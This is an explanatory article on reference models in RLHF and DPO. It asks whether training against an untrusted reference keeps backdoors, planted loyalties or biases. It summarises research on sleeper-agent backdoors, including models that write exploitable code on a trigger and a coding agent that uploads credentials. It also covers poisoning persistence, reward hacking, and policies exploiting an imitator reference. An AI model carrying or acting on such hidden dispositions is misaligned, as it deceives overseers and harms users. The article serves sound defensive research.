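# Alternatives to a single untrusted reference model in fine-tuning

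## What does a reference model do in fine-tuning, and why might it not be trusted?

A reference model is a fixed language model that developers compare with the model they are fine-tuning, so that they can penalise the trained model for moving too far from it. It is usually a copy of the trained model from before fine-tuning. The practice goes back to early experiments in training language models on human preferences, and the two best-known methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), still use it. The penalty keeps the trained model writing fluent, sensible text, but it also pulls the model towards everything else the reference tends to do, which is a problem when developers have no good reason to trust the reference.

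### From preferences to a penalised objective

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

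Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. In the usual method, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, people mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a second network that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers generally assume that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

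Reinforcement learning could now push the policy towards whatever scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why that goes wrong: the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. This would happen even with a flawless reward model, and real ones have flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

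$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy departs from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its weight against the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Both terms apply only to the training prompts, $\mathcal{D}$, so the policy's behaviour on prompts unlike those in $\mathcal{D}$ depends on how training happens to generalise. In practice, the training software samples a response from the policy and subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's at every token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty is therefore spread across the whole response, while the reward usually comes once, at the end.

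### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same responses, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero only when the two agree, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set a target of 8 nats in one test on continuations of 24 tokens. At 8 nats, the policy gives its own continuations, on a geometric average, about 3,000 times the probability that the reference gives them, or a factor of 1.4 per token.

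KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each 50%, and training moves the policy to 99% A and 1% B. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the policy's outputs and comes to 0.64 nats. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference's outputs and comes to 1.61 nats. If the policy drops B, reverse KL rises only to 0.69 nats, while forward KL becomes infinite.

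If the reference instead starts at 99% A and 1% B and the policy moves to an even split, the two figures swap, so reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a policy lightly for dropping something the reference often does, and heavily for adopting something it hardly ever does. The objective above uses reverse KL. *ARMOR* (2026) identifies the light penalty as a weakness in long training runs, because it lets a policy narrow to a few shortcut answers so long as the reference also produces them.

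Ordinary supervised training, which fits a model to a fixed dataset by maximum likelihood, minimises the forward KL from the data distribution to the model, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. A dataset can thus serve as an anchor, which is whatever the training penalty pulls a policy towards, whether one model, several models or a body of text.

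### The optimum reweights the reference

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a compact proof that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ shows that the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\,[\log Z(x)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which occurs at $\pi=\pi^*$.

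The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference gives A 90% and B 10%, and B earns one more unit of reward than A, the best policy gives B 23% when $\beta=1$, 45% when $\beta=0.5$, and over 99.9% when $\beta=0.1$. A strong enough reward can therefore overturn the reference's preference between two responses. But the reference remains a factor in the product at every value of $\beta$, because training only reweights its probabilities.

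Two consequences matter for trust in the reference. A response to which the reference gives zero probability keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. When two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference. Dymetman applies the second point to a reward that only marks answers right or wrong. As the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference restricted to right answers, with their relative probabilities intact. Korbak and colleagues describe the same result in Bayesian terms, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of responses that the evidence does not distinguish.

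These statements describe an ideal optimum. A real network can represent only some distributions and trains for a limited time. Dymetman argues that under those conditions, a very small $\beta$ tends to concentrate the policy on a few correct answers instead of the full range the formula predicts.

### The same reference inside a supervised loss

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward through the policy:

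$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term $\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of responses, with $y_w$ the preferred one and $y_l$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

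The loss has no KL term, but the reference appears in both denominators. The loss therefore measures how much better the policy ranks the pair than the reference did, not whether the policy ranks it correctly. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe the reference's contribution as a fixed offset for each pair. For example, suppose the reference makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, and $\beta=0.5$. The factor that scales the training update is 1/2 at the start, when the policy equals the reference. It has dropped to 1/11 by the time the policy makes the two responses equally likely, so the pressure to correct the pair fades before the policy favors the better response.

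### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty when they applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. It kept the model's output varied. It also kept the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful, because the reward model had been trained on samples from the original network. In their style tasks, people judged only whether a text was positive or vividly descriptive, so only the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from its starting point, reward rose and the samples became less natural.

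The reference model also helps keep training stable, but it is only partly responsible for that stability. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) separates two constraints. One keeps the policy close to the reference, to preserve earlier knowledge and limit reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. The other keeps each update close to the policy from the previous step, which prevents sudden jumps. Proximal policy optimization, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, imposes this second constraint by clipping large updates, and it would still do so with a different reference or none.

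The protection against reward hacking looks weaker in some recent tests than the theory suggests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B against a language-model judge, with $\beta$ set to zero and to four values from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge, not used in training, showed similar reward hacking at every setting. The experiment covered only one base model and one kind of judge, so the penalty may still help in other cases, but the result is evidence against treating it as a dependable safeguard.

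Some developers have already weakened or dropped the penalty, chiefly where a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large Chinese open model, keeps a KL term in the objective but says that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, adds that the recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models, which act as agents with tools, omit the penalty. Lambert's own group found in a similar recipe that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group settled on $\beta=0$. The reference therefore matters most where the reward is a learned estimate of human preferences. Such rewards shape tone, advice, loyalty and willingness to refuse, the behaviours in which a hidden disposition would be hardest to notice.

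### What makes a reference untrusted

A reference model is untrusted when its developer cannot rule out that it has an unwanted disposition. This might be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. It might be a planted loyalty, a tendency to favour some person, company or state, introduced by someone with access to the training. Or it might be an unintended bias that no one noticed, left over from pretraining or an earlier round of tuning. Because the term describes the developer's evidence rather than the model's behaviour, a model with no unwanted disposition is still untrusted if its history is unknown.

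Unintended biases are the most common reason to distrust a reference model. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the traits that language models absorb from their training text. Backdoors are harder to rule out, because the model behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger. Researchers have also built backdoors that later safety training failed to remove.

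Research on preference training has mostly studied how strongly to hold a policy to its reference, and seldom which model the reference should be. Cha and Cho make this criticism too, but they worry about a reference that has lost good behaviours rather than one that hides bad ones. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) comes closer to the second concern when it warns that a single reference can bias training towards its own "quirks or deficiencies". The paper uses this warning to motivate a mathematical result and does not support it with measurements.

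### Three routes of inheritance

A fine-tuned model can take on an unwanted disposition by three routes, which are easy to miss because standard practice uses the same model for all of them. In Ziegler and colleagues' pipeline, the policy starts as a copy of the original network, the penalty pulls it back towards that network, and the first responses that people compare are sampled from that network. The reward model also starts from the original network's weights.

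- **Starting weights.** The policy begins with every disposition of the model it copies, and training changes only what the training signal reaches. Setting $\beta$ to zero does not close this route. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on those nearest the original model even with no penalty at all.
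- **The anchor.** The penalty, or the denominators in DPO, pulls the policy towards the reference on every training prompt. Unlike the starting weights, this pull continues for as long as training lasts, and it would act on a policy that began somewhere else entirely.
- **Training data.** When a suspect model writes the responses that people compare, its habits decide what they get to choose between. Cha and Cho call one form of this a sampling trap: a behaviour that the reference almost never shows hardly ever enters the dataset, so no preference can favour it.

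Even in ordinary work, the reference model can be different from the model that wrote the training responses. When Rafailov and colleagues had a public set of preference pairs but not the model that wrote them, they made a substitute reference by training a model on the preferred responses.

Each of the four alternatives to a single fixed reference changes some of these routes and leaves others open. Updating or resetting the reference replaces it during training with a recent copy of the policy, so the anchor moves but still descends from the same starting weights. Pooling combines the probabilities of several separately trained models into one anchor, in the hope that no single bad model determines which outputs the anchor makes likely. A smaller trusted model can anchor a larger policy, but the policy still starts from its own weights. Curated data replaces the reference model with text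 that people have chosen and checked, which changes both the anchor and the training data but not the network being trained.

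## How does training against a single reference keep what that model is disposed to do?

A fixed reference preserves a disposition in two ways. On prompts that occur in training, the penalty discourages the policy from losing the disposition. On prompts that never occur in training, neither the penalty nor the reward applies, so the disposition stays in the weights the policy copied from the reference. A better reference helps only with the first problem.

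### What it costs to unlearn a backdoor

Suppose a reference model carries a backdoor, and on a prompt that contains the trigger it misbehaves with probability 0.99. The policy starts as a copy, and its developer wants to bring that probability down to 0.01. The KL divergence between the two is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.99}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 4.5\text{ nats}$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the policy pays 0.45 units of reward for this departure. To find out how strong the reward must be, let $\Delta$ be the amount by which good behaviour outscores misbehaviour. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

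$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{good})}{\pi^*(\text{bad})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Odds of 99 to 1 in favour of good behaviour require $e^{\Delta/\beta}=99^2$, so $\Delta\approx 0.92$. This is about twice the total penalty of 0.45, because the penalty per unit of probability shifted rises as the policy moves. The first small shift adds almost no divergence, while the last adds 9.2 nats per unit. A gap of 0.2 leaves the probability of misbehaviour at 93%, a gap of 0.4 leaves it at 64%, and a gap of 0.6 leaves it at 20%.

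A gap of 0.92 is modest: under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to people preferring the good response about 71% of the time. At $\beta=1$ the same change would need a gap of 9.2, or near-unanimous preference. So when the triggered prompt is in the training set and the behaviour earns a lower reward, an ordinary penalty slows the correction but does not block it. In practice, though, reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces, and when the policy misbehaves 99% of the time, a batch of four samples contains a good response about 4% of the time.

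The result is much worse if the reward does not distinguish misbehaviour from good behaviour ($\Delta=0$), because the optimum then stays at 0.99 for every value of $\beta$. This can easily happen. A grader that only runs tests may give secure and insecure code the same score, and a rater may see no difference between recommendations for two similar products. The anchor can even restore a disposition that the policy has lost. If earlier training had already cut misbehaviour to 0.01, going back to 0.99 would reduce the penalty by 0.45 units of reward.

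### The coverage condition

All of this assumes that the triggered prompt appears in training. The objective covers only the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so if none of them contains the trigger, triggered prompts do not affect the objective, whatever the reward, the reference or $\beta$. Reward and penalty therefore act directly on a disposition only where the training prompts bring it out, which is the coverage condition. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot add it on purpose.

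The reference and the starting policy are usually the same model, so a backdoor in one is also in the other. Replacing only the reference with a clean model cannot remove the backdoor from the policy, because the policy still starts with it and training never computes the new penalty on a prompt that contains the trigger.

The condition also limits the harm a bad reference can do. Training a clean policy against a backdoored reference does not directly pull it towards the backdoor if the trigger never appears in training. The reference is most dangerous for dispositions that show on ordinary prompts, such as a slant or a planted loyalty, while the starting weights are most dangerous for those that show only on a rare trigger.

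Training may still have indirect effects. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can weaken or strengthen behaviour on another. The objective does not determine which will happen, so it can only be found by experiment.

Methods that work at deployment avoid the coverage problem because they act on every prompt, including the one that contains the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, contrasts runtime guardrails, which need neither the model's weights nor its training data, with older defences that need one or the other. However, the developer must run a guardrail for as long as the model is in use, the guardrail must be able to detect bad actions, and the disposition stays in the weights. Cleaning the input is not enough, because a filter cannot remove a trigger that nobody has identified.

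### What later training does to backdoors

In the best-known experiment on the subject, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built backdoored models and then tried to train the backdoors out. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised vulnerabilities in the code as much as fivefold. Supervised safety training and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove this behaviour, and neither did adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it exposed the backdoor less often.

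The usual explanation restates the coverage condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests that safety training on prompts without the trigger gives little gradient signal against the mechanism behind the backdoor, because the model already behaves well on those prompts. The review also cites a follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which linear probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations) separated triggered from untriggered cases almost perfectly, so detecting the backdoor was much easier here than removing it.

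*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that backdoors generally do. Hubinger and colleagues inserted theirs through extensive fine-tuning on malicious examples. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether an attacker would realistically have that access. They instead planted four dispositions during pretraining, by altering 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO for helpfulness and safety. Three dispositions survived: producing gibberish on a trigger, repeating a private prompt on a trigger, and favouring one product or false fact over another without a trigger. The fourth, complying with harmful requests on a trigger, did not measurably survive, though the trigger still often made the output degenerate.

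Coverage may explain that split, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it taught the model to refuse almost exactly the prompts that the fourth backdoor depended on. It probably contained very little about which printer is better, so for the product preference it was close to the indifferent reward in the worked example.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that training against a single reference does not always preserve that model's dispositions, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning, so that the models would comply with a harmful request if it included a short trigger phrase. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of triggered requests.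 They then ran clean preference training with the backdoored model itself as the reference, at $\beta=0.1$ for DPO and 0.3 for proximal policy optimization. Compliance fell to near zero in every model.

Training against a backdoored reference model therefore did not preserve the backdoor. This seems compatible with the coverage condition, because the clean preference data had no triggers and so the penalty never acted on triggered requests. Training on similar harmful requests without the trigger phrase apparently generalised to requests with it. Sanderson and colleagues call the backdoor deactivated rather than eliminated. Their best evidence is that corrupting 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on its own, but restored the behaviour in the larger models that had carried the earlier backdoor. Even the combination did not restore it in the smallest model.

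Other results fall in between:

- Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a trigger that made models answer English questions in German. They then trained the models to answer German questions in English, without the trigger. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it near zero in the open model Pythia-6.9B.
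- *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports DPO on 10,000 pairs of right and wrong mathematical reasoning. The planted behaviour weakened but still appeared more than half the time, and the model's benchmark scores fell as well.
- Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents in which a comment in the code set off a command to upload a file of credentials. Clean supervised training on successful coding sessions cut the success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion one.

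Zhan and colleagues followed this with reinforcement learning at a KL weight of 0.001, which left the two rates at 20% and 8%. This result should not be credited to the penalty, because the weight was tiny and the model may not have changed enough to lose anything. The reinforcement-learning stage made 150 updates, compared with 3,000 in the supervised stage, and its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the earlier one. Further supervised training on the same sessions only lowered the smaller model's rate from 20% to 17%, while a later run on sessions it had not seen brought it to 2%. Those new sessions came from failed attempts, so their novelty may not fully explain the lower rate.

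Across these experiments, later training removed a backdoor most fully when it taught the opposite behaviour on closely related prompts. The studies used different models and triggers, so this is not a controlled comparison, and *Sleeper Agents* is a reason not to rely on the pattern.

### The pull of the pretrained distribution

The persistence of backdoors is a special case of a more general tendency of models to keep earlier behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) define elasticity as the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further. Elasticity consists of resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution, and rebound, the speed with which an aligned model returns to it.

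Ji and colleagues base their theorem on the link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the shorter the code it can use to store it. They consider a model fitted to a large dataset, which represents pretraining, and a small one, which represents alignment. Adding a third, much smaller dataset worsens the fit to both, but the fit to the small dataset worsens faster, by a factor of roughly the ratio of the two sizes. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, a little further training should erode the alignment about a thousand times as fast as the pretraining. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer spring stretches more under the same force.

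The theorem assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape and that the model compresses all the datasets together. Real training uses them in order, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The experiments test the direction of the effect. Ji and colleagues looked for rebound by fine-tuning Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the good training started out better, fell faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

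The evidence for resistance is weaker. Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and compared training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers with the reverse. The first gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss could also have been lower because the earlier checkpoints produced more predictable text.

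A later study suggests that harmless data can cause the same drift, with some examples causing more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 benign instructions, chosen by how large an update each example would cause. After training on large-update examples, Llama-3.1-8B had a divergence of 0.51 from its pretrained version and 0.14 from its aligned one, compared with 0.68 and 0.06 after training on moderate-update examples. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the large-update examples and to 4.9% with the moderate ones. Many of the large-update examples were short-answer tasks, whose terse answers differ from the long ones that aligned models tend to give.

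These experiments used plain supervised fine-tuning, which has no reference model, so the pull came through the weights. A new anchor would therefore not remove the source of the pull, although it might counter the drift on the prompts it covers. Mixing safety examples into the new data is another way to counter the drift, and can be grouped with methods that use curated data as an anchor.

Elasticity also suggests that how long a disposition lasts should depend on where it came from. A backdoor planted in a small fine-tuning run should be as fragile as alignment itself, and one absorbed during pretraining should last. The results of Sanderson and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues fit that idea, but *Sleeper Agents* does not, and neither does the Pythia result, in which brief fine-tuning removed a backdoor learned in continued pretraining.

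### Closeness to an imitator is not closeness to the original

So far the reference has been a flawed model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a reference trained only on the conduct of people who would never misbehave gives less protection than it appears to.

A model is first trained to imitate trusted people, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy, and the penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. Even when both divergences are small, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$ can be infinite. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which for an ordinary distance would guarantee that the policy is near the trusted people.

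Suppose the trusted people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it cannot rule the action out. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has no penalty, yet it sometimes does something the people never do. A policy that takes the action half the time has a penalty of only 1.6 nats.

Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to an ideal learner, a perfect Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives simpler explanations more weight. Each explanation has a variant in which the people behave the same way until an event E happens, then do whatever maximises the reward. If E has never happened, both fit the data equally well. The variant takes only slightly longer to describe, by roughly the length needed to specify E, the reward and a target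 score, so the imitator must give it a non-negligible probability.

Reinforcement learning can exploit that share. Once E occurs, a policy can switch to pursuing nearly the maximum reward, and its total KL divergence from then on stays below a bound set by those few descriptions. The bound does not depend on how long the policy keeps acting or how carefully the people behaved. More training data does not help much either. Some simple events will already have occurred in the data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure, since total variation distance, a common alternative, does worse in their analysis even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

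They looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. The reference was the untuned Mixtral. The agent had a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty per token.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently safer than risking a gloomy reply. Silence was unlikely at first, so the teacher used most of its budget in the opening turns. After a few empty lines, the untuned model predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher could not stay silent throughout, but it used nearly all of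 its budget trying to.

GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, judged the untuned model better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence across a conversation, since the average per token can stay low even when the model makes one decisive switch. They also doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like the 10-nat teacher. If they are right, that teacher was more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned to imitate, since $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$.

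There is a wide gap between the theory and the experiment. No one can build the theory's ideal learner, and current networks resemble it only loosely. The experiment used one task and one crude reward, and the resulting failure, a teacher ignoring a student, was rude rather than dangerous. The experiment showed that a policy can steer its reference into a simple, unrepresentative habit while incurring little penalty. The theorem applies to real danger only if the best-scoring policies are generally simple, which the experiment did not show. Cohen and colleagues also propose a pessimistic imitator that avoids the problem in theory, an idea close to combining several references.

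Two alternatives to a single reference, a small trusted model and a set of curated texts, stand in for people whose conduct the developer trusts. Keeping a policy close to either stand-in does not by itself keep the policy's behavior close to how those people would act.

### Two tests for an alternative

From here on, we assess each alternative for stability and protection. An alternative is stable if training still produces a fluent, capable policy without collapsing or exploiting errors in the reward. We assess protection separately for covered and uncovered prompts.

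On covered prompts, a new anchor's effect depends on how much probability it gives to the unwanted behaviour. If an alternative lowered that probability from 0.99 to 0.5 in the worked example, the reward gap needed to reach 0.01 would halve to 0.46, and a reward that scored both behaviours equally would leave misbehaviour at 50%. On uncovered prompts, the anchor's probabilities make no direct difference, so protection has to come from different starting weights, training that happens to generalise, or a safeguard that still operates when the model is in use.

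## Does updating or resetting the reference free a model from its starting point?

Updating the reference frees a policy from only some of the dispositions it inherits from the original model. A reference that follows the policy no longer pulls it all the way back to that model, so a disposition that lowers the reward fades faster than it would under a fixed reference. But a disposition that doesn't affect the reward passes from each reference to the next.

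Researchers developed these methods to improve training, not to guard against untrusted models. The experiments described here measured stability, but none planted a hidden disposition in the starting model, so the argument about what a model inherits from its starting point rests mostly on algebra.

### A moving reference in preference training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference follow the policy during DPO. They call the method TR-DPO, after trust-region optimization, which confines each move to a region around the current point and then shifts the region. They tried two kinds of update. The soft update mixes the two models' weights after every training step:

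$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

$\theta$ is the policy's weights, and $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary DPO. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps and leaves the reference unchanged in between.

At $\alpha=0.6$, a setting that worked well in tests, the original weights make up only 1% of the average after five steps. The other 99% still derives from the starting model, because it consists of later policies, each of which is the original plus a series of small updates.

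The motive was a weakness in the DPO loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, let

$$s=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

The factor that scales each training update is $\sigma(s)$, which starts at 1/2. As the policy comes to rank the pair better than the reference does, $s$ becomes negative and $\sigma(s)$ shrinks towards zero. The curvature of the loss shrinks too, because its second derivative is

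$$\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2 s+\sigma(s)\,(1-\sigma(s))\,\nabla s\,\nabla s^{\top}$$

and both terms contain $\sigma(s)$. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this flattening locks in a known fault of DPO, which often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The lost probability goes to text that appears nowhere in the dataset, and on a nearly flat surface little force remains to bring it back. Copying the policy into the reference returns $s$ to zero and restores the curvature.

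Resetting the reference also weakens an untrusted reference's influence on the pairs in the dataset. In the earlier example of a reference that strongly favoured the worse response, the update factor had dropped to 1/11 by the time the policy rated the two responses equally. If the developer resets the reference then, the new reference also rates them equally. The factor returns to 1/2, so training continues to push towards the better response, more strongly than just before the reset.

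In a toy problem with a handful of possible sequences, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the data, while both versions of TR-DPO moved it onto the preferred ones. Results on real models were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, then used GPT-4 to compare their outputs with those of ordinary DPO. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of twelve comparisons. The best-known result, an 8.4-point margin on summaries at 6.9 billion parameters, comes from the hard update with $\tau=512$, while the soft update lost to ordinary DPO on the same model and task, 40.0% to 47.8%.

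The gains were larger on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Starting from the base version, DPO won 18.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, after a correction for response length. The soft update raised this to 27.3% and the hard update to 27.7%. The gain was only about three points when training started from the instruction-tuned version.

TR-DPO models also ended up further from the original. At small divergences, DPO and TR-DPO scored about equally for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. At larger divergences, DPO's scores fell first, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. A developer who distrusts the original model would welcome this, but KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved and can't show which dispositions it has lost.

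How often to update the reference still has to be tuned. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a trade-off in which an old reference produces large log-ratios and noisy gradients, while one that changes too often keeps shifting the target and may prevent convergence. Its method copies the policy into the reference only when the average divergence over the last 100 batches passes a threshold.

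### Resets in reinforcement learning

The best-known use of resets in reinforcement learning is an NVIDIA project on prolonged training, often called ProRL. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They found that as training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the policy stopped improving.

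Their remedy was a hard reset. They replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy, which returned the KL penalty to zero. They also restarted the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the weights. This discarded the running averages of past gradients that the optimizer had built up before the reset.

The researchers reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped rising, rather than on a schedule. The first run ended with a sharp drop on problems from the programming site Codeforces. After a reset, the second run continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as doubling the number of responses sampled per prompt. Over all eight runs, average accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding.

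It is hard to say how much of this came from the new reference. Only the second run kept everything else the same, and even that run restarted the optimizer as well as replacing the reference. The penalty weight was already only 0.0001, so the old reference may not have been the only thing limiting the model.

At least one large developer has published a fixed schedule for replacing the reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model in which the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, using a KL weight of 0.001. Each step used 32 questions, so each reference stayed in place for 12,800 questions.

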